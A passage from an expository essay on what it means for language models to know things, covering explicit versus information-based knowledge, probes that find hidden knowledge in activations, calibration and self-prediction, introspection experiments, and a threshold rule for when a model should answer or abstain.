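Nothing so far guarantees that a "Yes" is right, and Halpern and colleagues accept that Xp on its own describes a belief. They call an algorithm *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only when the component has information-based knowledge of p, and "No" only when the component lacks that knowledge. With a sound algorithm, Xp implies Kp, so whatever the component explicitly knows is true. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is trivially sound. If a sound algorithm never outputs "?", explicit and information-based knowledge coincide, and the component is again logically omniscient.

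Explicit knowledge need not obey the axioms of S5. An algorithm may output "Yes" for p and for "if p then q", but "?" for q. It may also output "Yes" for p but "?" for "the component explicitly knows p", so the KK principle can fail. The component still has *information-based* knowledge of what it explicitly knows, because the algorithm's output depends only on the component's own state, but it may be unable to use that knowledge.

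For a more practical example, suppose two people intercept the same encrypted message, but only one has the secret key, which might be the factorisation of a large published number. Since only one original text could have produced the message, both people know that text in the information-based sense, but only the person with the key knows it explicitly. Halpern and colleagues remark that we can count the key as part of either her data or her algorithm, and that the best division depends on the application.

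They also think that engineers often mean explicit knowledge when they say that a process knows something. For example, a rule might say that a sender should keep sending a bit until it knows that the receiver has it. The sender might learn this early from a third component, whose message could exist only if the receiver already had the bit. In practice, the sender usually does not use such clues and waits for the acknowledgement. The engineer who wrote the rule meant that the sender should stop when a particular test succeeds. So engineers' talk of what processes know gives the information-based definition less support than it seemed to.

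### Three hours is too long

Zeynep Soysal accepts that knowing depends on a system's algorithms but thinks that Halpern, Moses and Vardi tie knowing too closely to answering questions. A baseball player may know where a ball will land for the purpose of catching it, even though he couldn't tell anyone where that is. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's definition also sets no time limit. A player who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land does not know it while the ball is in the air.

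Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, therefore proposes that a person knows p if she can easily and correctly compute that p is true, and so can make her actions depend on it. In the simplest version, this means that:

1. her algorithm outputs "Yes" for p within a short time ε, and
2. p is true.

Soysal suggests a few seconds for ε but allows it to vary with context. The output can be any behaviour, spoken or not, that would tend to satisfy the person's desires if p and her other beliefs were true.

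Her example is Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. Ola can order the right amount of school gear, but she doesn't know whether 6,299 is prime. It is, so she lacks one consequence of what she knows. But she knows that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824, even if she has never thought about 19,822, because she could give the answer at once.

Soysal describes Ola in terms of situations by adding impossible ones, such as one in which the school has 6,299 students and 6,299 is not prime. Ola can't easily rule this situation out, so she doesn't know that the number of students is prime. She can easily rule out one in which 19,822 + 2 is 19,825. Knowledge is still truth in every situation left open, as it was for the thermometer, but which situations are left open now depends on what the knower can quickly compute.

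E.P., the man who could find his bathroom but not say where it was, has no explicit knowledge of its location if such knowledge requires being able to answer a question about it. On Soysal's definition he knows the location, because the fact guides his steps quickly and correctly. Her definition treats using a fact as the essential kind of access to it, and reporting the fact as one way of using it.

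However, requiring only that the output be true is too weak, because someone who says "prime" to every number would count as knowing that 6,299 is prime. Soysal treats truth as a minimum and suggests further conditions, such as the same algorithm also being right in similar situations. The soundness condition of Halpern, Moses and Vardi already excludes this person, since she would also say that 6,300 is prime.

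It is hard to say which procedure counts as a language model's own. Software can pick the most probable token at every step, generate a thousand answers by picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or let the model write pages of reasoning before it answers. A fact may come out through one of these procedures and not the others. A model's activations may also carry a fact that none of these procedures brings out.

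### Ranking five answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure whether models have such hidden knowledge. Instead of checking a single answer, they collect many correct and incorrect answers to a question and use the model to give each a score. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that way of scoring, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

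K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are two correct answers and three incorrect ones, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
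| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's output probabilities rank "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, but "The city of Canberra" above only Perth, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. The probe's scores rank "Canberra" above all three incorrect answers and "The city of Canberra" above two of them, so K = 5/6, or about 0.83. The relative gap is (5/6 − 3/6) ÷ (3/6), or about 67 per cent. Random scores would give K = 0.5 on average, so in this example the output probabilities are no better than chance.

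Gekhman and colleagues call K "internal" knowledge when the scores come from the model's activations and "external" knowledge when they come from its output probabilities. "Expressed knowledge" is a clearer name for the second kind, which is visible in the output. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi called information-based knowledge external because an outside observer ascribes it. Hidden knowledge, which only someone with a probe can find, is closer to their meaning of the word.

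A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, on this definition, if some internal way of scoring gives a significantly higher average K than *every* way of scoring from the output. The experiment compared a probe with three output scores:

- the probability that the model writes the answer,
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

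The roughly 1,700 questions were about who people were married to, which companies made particular products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. They added the correct answer to the list if the model had not produced it.

### Never once in a thousand tries

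The probe ranked answers better than any of the three output scores for all four kinds of question and all three main models. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 48 per cent for Mistral-7B, but only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the gap was 12.5 per cent.

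For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 tries. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, the figure fell to 7.2 per cent of the questions.

The probe could also do much better than the output when the model sometimes produced a correct answer. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Its 1,000 answers included "Volvo", which counts as correct, but not the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four incorrect ones, so K = 1, which the definition treats as perfect knowledge.

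It is odd to call this perfect knowledge. The probe's scores estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and it gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.08, so it rated each correct answer as more likely wrong than right. "Volvo" was barely ahead of "BMW Group", at 0.065. Someone who gives Volvo Buses slightly less than an even chance of being the maker doesn't believe that it is the maker, so on the traditional analysis she doesn't know it. A random ordering of six answers would also put both correct ones on top one time in fifteen, so this example is weak evidence on its own, although chance can't explain the average gap across all the questions.

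The practical gains were modest too. When the models picked the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, the figure rose to 32 per cent, so the probe still ranked a wrong answer first for about two-thirds of the questions.

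Other studies have found that a model's activations can be more informative than its answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics by fitting a linear formula to the activations of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Fitted with only a few dozen known values, the formula often gave better estimates than the models' written answers, especially for less common statistics.

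### Zebras that fly

Some of the early evidence that models encode truth came from false statements that a model would be unlikely to write. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which they made by swapping in a random wrong detail. A probe might distinguish these from true statements by detecting that they are strange rather than that they are false.

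Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got much the same results. They then made it harder in two ways. They replaced the random falsehoods with ones that the model itself found plausible, and they tested probes on the model's own answers to trivia questions. The probes' average accuracy at the best layer fell each time:

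| What the probe had to judge | Llama 2-7b | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| The original true and false statements | 83% | 71% |
| Statements with more plausible falsehoods | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the probes were of little use on the trivia answers. The test was demanding, though, because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in about five of ten attempts, assuming it then had some knowledge of the answer. They also tested only two models, which are now several years old.

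The probes may also have read the activations at the wrong token, the last one in each statement. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that information about an answer's correctness is concentrated at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured how often a probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one to a different question, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For trivia answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, the figure was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. The best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75.

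Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which the activations identified the correct answer while the model kept giving a wrong one. But their probes carried over only to tasks that required similar skills. For example, a probe trained to spot errors in recalling facts did not carry over to judging whether a film review was favourable. They conclude that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

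This is evidence against a single internal signal that marks whatever is true, but weaker evidence against knowledge of particular facts. A person who notices wrong notes by ear and wrong sums by checking the digits can still know both music and arithmetic. However, a probe that works on only one kind of question may have learned to detect the usual errors in that kind of question rather than what is true.

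### Confidence, difficulty and recall

A probe could predict whether an answer is right just by measuring the model's confidence, which would reveal nothing hidden because confidence already shows in the output probabilities. Carmichael (2026) tested 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* and found that adjusting for output confidence removed 60.3 per cent of the probes' signal on average. The rest varied with the models' design and training, and he could not recover it from their outputs.

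In practice, a model's activations may add very little to what its output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much error detection improved when activations were added to a detector that already used the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, the score rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a task about whether certain identifiers existed, it rose by less than 0.005, but the output-based detector was already close to perfect on that task. The gains were too consistent to be chance.

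Another possibility is that the probe detects hard questions. Models make more mistakes about obscure topics, and the topic is plain from the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from prompt features alone, such as the category of the question. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure items, but neither difference exceeded the noise.

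The paper suggests this is because the model itself determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must encode that choice. Whether the answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

A model trained on the hundred websites that wrongly date the village church to 1412 would recall "1412" just as it recalls a true date, so a probe could not distinguish the two. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found this pattern in real errors. They report that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. Some false answers produce activations much like those of true answers, while others form a distinct group that a probe can detect. Such a probe can show that the model has nothing to recall, but not whether what it recalls is true.

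### From "Correctness Is a Direction" to "Mostly Not"

The comparison with the output reversed the conclusion of one paper. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) originally argued that models' activations identify correct answers far better than their outputs do. They averaged the differences between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then scored each new answer by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction.

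On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48 to 80 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46 to 59 per cent. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of five models by 38 to 52 percentage points.

The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and its new abstract covers twelve models. In all 36 comparisons on benchmarks that test knowledge, the direction did worse than the best result from asking the model to choose a lettered option. TruthfulQA is the exception.

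The reversal probably comes from the new baseline. The original version scored each option by the probability of its text after the question, adjusted for length. The model never saw the options side by side, and a correct answer could score badly because its wording was unusual. Multiple-choice tests for models normally list the options with letters and ask for a letter. The original gap therefore mostly measured the weakness of that scoring method.

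The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. The models may represent the truth and still repeat the misconception, but the direction may instead reflect the cautious style of the true answers. It came from fifty TruthfulQA questions, and the original paper describes the false answers there as overconfident. In the original experiments, the direction from the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA.

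The revision shows a weakness in Gekhman and colleagues' evidence but doesn't refute their finding, since they used different questions and also compared their probe with the model's own judgement of whether an answer was true. By their definition, hidden knowledge must exceed what *every* output score reveals, but they tested only three. None of the three let the model see all the candidate answers at once, so a better way of asking might narrow or close the gap.

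A pupil who can't name the maker of a bus may still pick it from a list, and whether she has then expressed that knowledge depends on how the teacher sets the test. If picking the right answer counted as expressing it, the models' knowledge would no longer count as hidden, but they would still be unable to produce some answers without being shown them.

### Is it the model's knowledge or the probe's?

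A probe learns from examples, so it could learn the facts from them. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping every person, product or other item in the training questions out of the test questions. They also checked that the training facts did not help classify the test answers. This is good evidence that the information came from the model.

Even if a probe can extract information from a model's activations, the model may not be able to use it. Suppose an engineer connects a factoring program to a register that holds 8,051, and the program prints "83 and 97". The number in the register determines those factors, but the program supplied the ability to find them. In the terms of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, the activations are data in the model's local state, while the probe is an algorithm in the researcher's. The model and the probe together may have explicit knowledge that the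 model alone lacks.

In the case of the economic estimates, a model's activations might represent that a county is rural and poor, and the formula might have learned from a few dozen counties that such places tend to have high unemployment. The inference about unemployment would then come from the formula, not the model. *Revealing economic facts* reports that formulas trained on other statistics, without any known values for the one being estimated, could also beat the written answers. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the other statistics may be related to the same features of a county.

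A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which is simpler than factoring and which the model's next layer could easily compute too. The information is therefore easy to extract, but Soysal's definition requires that the system's *own* algorithm extract it and be able to act on it. If no part of the model computes the weighted sum, that sum can't affect what the model does.

What the probe finds is also not information-based knowledge in the strict sense, because the definition allows no exceptions. A probe that ranks the correct answer higher 85 per cent of the time shows only that an answer is more likely to be true given certain activations.

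The best way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to intervene. Researchers can change the model's activations so that the probe's reading changes, disturb as little else as possible, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When researchers altered the Othello network's representation of the board, its moves changed to match. Gekhman and colleagues mention several studies that "steered" models into correctly answering questions they had previously got wrong. Steering shows that a model's later layers *can* respond to a signal, but a strong enough intervention may also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Researchers should therefore also try removing the signal, because a model that behaves exactly as before wasn't using it.

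This test is harder to apply to hidden knowledge, which by definition does little to help the model produce the right answer. The tacit knowledge Davies described would pass easily, because it has to produce the behaviour it explains. To show that Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58, researchers would have to look for an effect on something other than its answer to that question. They could ask how many passengers a B58 carries, or where to find a spare part for one. If Gemma answered as though the B58 were a Volvo bus, but answered as though it were a BMW engine after researchers removed the probe's signal, it would be somewhat like E.P., who could use a fact he couldn't state. If removing the signal changed nothing, it would be more accurate to say only that the model's activations carry some information about the answer.

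Another approach is to train the model to say what it could not say before. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, gave a model a question and a few related facts that were not enough to answer it, and trained it to write down the missing facts. An untrained copy of the model then tried to answer with the extra facts in its prompt. If the copy was wrong without the extra facts and right with them, the facts had made the difference. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of questions that require several facts rose from 24.4 to 31.3 per cent. Another language model judged that over 80 per cent of the added facts did not follow from the prompt, and that more than half could not be brought out by direct questions.

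The copy clearly used these facts, but only after they had become text in its prompt. The training could also have taught the model some of these facts. This is unlikely to explain everything, since a model trained on one set of questions also improved on four sets it hadn't trained on, from 27.6 to 33.9 per cent on average.

If the training supplied no new facts, we might say that the model's data stayed the same and its algorithm improved, so the model now has explicit knowledge of what it previously knew only in the information-based sense. But a language model's weights hold both its facts and its procedures, and training changes them together. As with the secret key, we can separate data from algorithm in more than one way, and whether the model knew the facts before the training may depend on which way we choose.

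## Can language models tell what they know, and does it matter?

Researchers can use a probe to learn something about what a model knows, but the model may be unable to report that knowledge itself. Whether it can is a question about second-order knowledge, and one way to test this is to ask the model to predict its own success.

### "I know" as a prediction

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this in two ways on models with up to 52 billion weights. In the first, a model wrote an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. The model could often tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and it did better if it first saw several of its other attempts. But this is mainly a judgement about the answer, because in this set-up the model could not tell whose answer it was reading and would judge someone else's in the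 same way.

The second test comes closer to second-order knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict, before it saw any answer, how likely it was to answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". To find the right value for a question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were correct, then:

P(IK) = 20/30 ≈ 0.67

A model can be good at such predictions in two ways. It is *calibrated* if, for example, it gets about 70 per cent of questions right when it gives itself a 70 per cent chance. It is *sensitive* if it gives higher numbers to the questions it can answer than to those it can't. Someone who gets 60 per cent of a quiz right and says "60 per cent" before every question is perfectly calibrated but not sensitive, because her predictions don't distinguish the questions she will get right from those she will get wrong.

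The table shows the largest model's sensitivity, which is the chance that it rates a question it usually answers correctly above one it usually doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of question | Trained to predict on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
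| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia therefore helped with other subjects, though sometimes only a little. Calibration carried over less well. For example, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly all the story questions.

The predictions also changed with the contents of the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18 per cent chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This increase was appropriate because the article gave the model information it could use.

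However, P(IK) predicts success, which isn't the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model has to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks at random, it will be right about three times in four. It should therefore predict a 75 per cent chance of success, even though it may not know that any particular number is composite.

### Settled answers and true answers

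A year later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 models could partly recognise the limits of their knowledge, but much less well than people can. More recent work has looked at what a model's confidence depends on.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten small open-weight models how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the models stated it as a number before training and the researchers read it from a probe afterwards.

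On topics unlike those in the training, though, the trained confidence tracked how settled the model's answer was more closely than whether it was right. Yax and colleagues measure this by the consistency of the answer:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option. Suppose a model gives 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of three others, including the right one. Its consistency is about 0.88, but it will almost never answer correctly.

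For one model, confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model uses two methods. It can detect how settled its own answer is, which works for any subject, or it can learn its track record on a subject, as an observer might. If a model had learned from a hundred websites that the village church dates from 1412, and had no record of being wrong about churches, neither method would reveal that the date was false. Training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each was predicting the accuracy of the model it had been before training.

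Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) drew a harsher conclusion from the finding that activations reflect recall and not truth, which they stated in their title, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there, with much the same activations in both cases. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on such mistakes, where guessing would score 0.5, but 0.86 to 0.93 on mistakes where the model had little to recall and made something up.

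The title is now a question, and the new version says only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. This describes the results more accurately. About 84 per cent of the model's errors were inventions, which are the easier type to detect. The share was lower for famous subjects, but still about 70 per cent.

### Accurate reports and privileged access

Accurate self-report doesn't establish that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, because the model could predict its success just as well by judging how hard a question is, without examining itself. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a class can predict that more pupils will know the capital of France than when a village church was built.

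Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally good but had learned from different texts. Each model predicted a higher chance of answering correctly on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right. The difference was only 5 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the predictions depended mostly on the question and slightly on the model.

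*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used a stricter comparison. It measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model can look inward, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The paper found no such advantage across 21 models. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood them. The lack of an advantage isn't strong evidence against knowledge of grammar, since English speakers also follow rules they can't state.

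In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions using models' activations instead of their reports. They trained one classifier to predict from a model's own activations whether that model would answer correctly. Other classifiers made the same prediction from the activations of different models reading the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations generally gave no clear advantage.

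But the three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a classifier can do well by predicting whether the *other* model knows the answer. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, each model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts but none for mathematics. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have stored, whereas the same sums are hard for all of them.

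This is good evidence that a model's activations contain some information about its own knowledge that another model's activations don't. But a classifier extracted that information, so this doesn't show that the model itself can use it.

Privileged access is also hard to apply to a model, because researchers can record every activation of an open-weight model, so none of its states are completely inaccessible to them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model with an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) ask whether the model's way of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

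Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had counted a model's correct reports of its temperature as introspection in a "lightweight" sense that doesn't need privileged access. But whatever the setting, a model tends to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Another model can guess the temperature from the same text just as accurately.

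*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar weakness in two other tests. In one, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier using only the lists of numbers a model assigns to words before it processes them in context, and the classifier sorted the sentences as well as the model did. When they made the groups arbitrary, so that the sentences' meaning didn't help, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common group.

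The other test used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this as well as the model or better, perhaps by relying on how famous the places were. The models may still have introspected in these tests, but their success is not evidence that they did.

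### Planted thoughts

In some experiments, a model does have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of answers they would give, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same record of that behaviour. The advantage disappeared for longer answers and for predicting whether a user's hints would sway the model. The training also brought no clear improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

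The models may have worked out the answer and read off its second character. Das and Salow's traveller similarly finds out whether she knows her friends' addresses by recalling where they live. Others can't use this method to learn about her, but it doesn't require a model to represent its own states *as* its states. Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense does require this. They compare it to a computer program obtaining a description of the values in its memory, as well as using them.

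In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first appeared in 2025) took a more direct approach. He added a pattern representing some concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model could not get the answer from the prompt. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of the injections and almost never reported one that hadn't happened.

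It is unclear what the models detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice an injection and then invent its content, with "apple" as the most common wrong guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people make up reasons for their preferences. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had detected injections often reported one in these trials too. Given a choice between "my thoughts were altered" and "the text was altered", the models couldn't reliably tell which had happened. They may have noticed only that something was odd, a possibility Lindsey himself mentions.

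A model can also fail to report a change that is easy to find in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-weight model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which sentence was affected. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. The model had learned to report information that was already in its activations early in training. But a probe could do better than chance even on a network with random weights, so locating the sentence may need only a simple readout. When the researchers made the change a few layers later, the trained model identified the correct sentence only 37.7 per cent of the time.

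Two other studies offer more support for introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents indirect evidence that a model processes information about an altered state before deciding what to report, which is closer to what Singh and colleagues ask for. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied self-reports about ordinary behaviour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for a hundred invented characters, each with random preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, gave different weights to a washing machine's noise, price and other features. The training data contained only the choices and never stated the preferences.

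The researchers then asked the model, in separate conversations, how much weight each character gave to each feature. Partway through training, the model's choices fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only weakly with the weights its choices revealed (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

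Atkinson and colleagues also found that models whose reports were accurate used more similar parts of the network for choosing and reporting. This suggests that the reports were *grounded*, meaning that they came from the same source as the choices and didn't just happen to agree with them. The finding is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to report what it already uses, although it comes only from a narrow setting.

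*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, though most of these experiments used models well behind the best current ones.

### From the document or from memory?

Albert knew the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but did not know where he had learned it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can report where an answer came from, and what such reports depend on.

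Researchers gave four models a one-sentence document and a question. When asked for the capital of France, a model answered "Tokyo" if the document gave Tokyo as the capital, because its instructions were to trust a relevant document. If the document was about Canada, the model answered "Paris". The researchers then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The model normally answered "document" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

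The model might produce this report by rereading the document, or by checking the answer against what it knows. It might instead rely on a trace left over from answering. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each word in a *cache*, so that it can draw on them later without repeating the work. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source:

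- They removed the stored results for the document, or replaced them with those for a different document. The report never changed in any of the four models, even though a model with a new document could quote it correctly.
- They took two conversations with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", where one had a document naming Paris and the other did not. They copied the stored results for the question and answer from one conversation into the other. The report then followed the copy every time, although the document and all the words stayed the same.

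So the report depends on a trace of how the model answered, not just on rereading the document or judging the answer, which was "Paris" in both conversations. In the two smaller models, the researchers also found a pattern in the cache that they could add or subtract to reverse nearly every report. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. When they applied the pattern *while* the model was answering, between 51 and 85 per cent of answers switched from one source to the other.

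Afendulev and colleagues note that they used one wording of the question about sources and mostly very simple documents. They kept only conversations in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report, so the results don't measure how often such reports are accurate. They also don't know what the trace represents. It may record which source the model used, or only that a document supporting the answer was available. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", it may still have answered from memory.

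The reports are therefore grounded in the model's earlier processing, but they don't show privileged access, since anyone who reads the document can predict them. They can also be wrong. After a transplant, a model whose document was about Canada reported that "Paris" had come from the document. People make similar mistakes when they remember a story but forget who told it to them.

### Knowing and judging that one knows

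Whether someone knows a fact and whether she thinks she knows it can vary independently:

| | Judges that it knows | Judges that it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the fact** | Right: Susan sees the rain and says that she knows it is raining. | Wrong: Albert thinks he is guessing the date of Elizabeth's death. |
| **Does not know the fact** | Wrong: a model is sure that the village church dates from 1412. | Right: a model gives itself little chance with the rodeo question and says so. |

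A model can correctly judge whether it knows a fact without having second-order knowledge. For example, a model that claims to know everything is right about each fact it does know, but only because it always gives the same answer. To find out whether a model can tell what it knows, we have to compare both rows of the table and see whether its judgement changes with what it knows. A thermometer doesn't belong in the table because it makes no judgement about itself.

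Suppose, then, that a model gives the right answer to a question but denies knowing it. Whether this counts against its knowing the fact depends on the account of knowledge:

- *Information-based knowledge.* It doesn't count at all. By positive introspection, the model even knows that it knows the fact. It just can't report this.
- *Explicit knowledge.* It depends on which procedure we treat as the model's own. The procedure that answers "What is the capital of France?" may succeed where the one that answers "Do you know the capital of France?" fails.
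- *Instrumental and tacit knowledge.* It doesn't count, because what matters is whether the model reliably succeeds, or whether one mechanism lies behind its answers.
- *The traditional analysis.* It is evidence that the model lacks the belief, as some critics say of Albert. Other evidence can outweigh it, for example if the model would bet heavily on the answer.
- *The KK principle.* On this principle, a model without second-order knowledge lacks the first-order knowledge too. But a false denial needn't show that second-order knowledge is missing, since the model may have it and fail to express it.
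- *Sellars's view.* It counts heavily, because a speaker must recognise that her own reports are reliable. Sosa would say only that the model lacks reflective knowledge.

Reliabilists will mostly say that a model can know something even if it denies knowing it, because a process can be reliable even if the believer has a poor opinion of it. The opposite mistake, where a model claims to know what it doesn't, is harder for them. Nagel complains that Truetemp accepts whatever temperature comes into his head, and a model that says "Paris" and an invented birthplace with equal assurance may seem to be doing the same. Even "Paris" would then come from an unreliable habit of saying whatever comes up. But there is evidence that models process recalled facts and inventions differently, so a reliabilist can reply that "Paris" comes from recall, which may be reliable even when the model's way of expressing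 confidence is not.

### Saying "I don't know"

Even if knowing doesn't require any access to one's knowledge, a model needs some for deciding when not to answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. It should therefore answer only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

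If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, as it might be when a doctor asks about a dose, the model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. To follow this rule, the model needs a calibrated and sensitive estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

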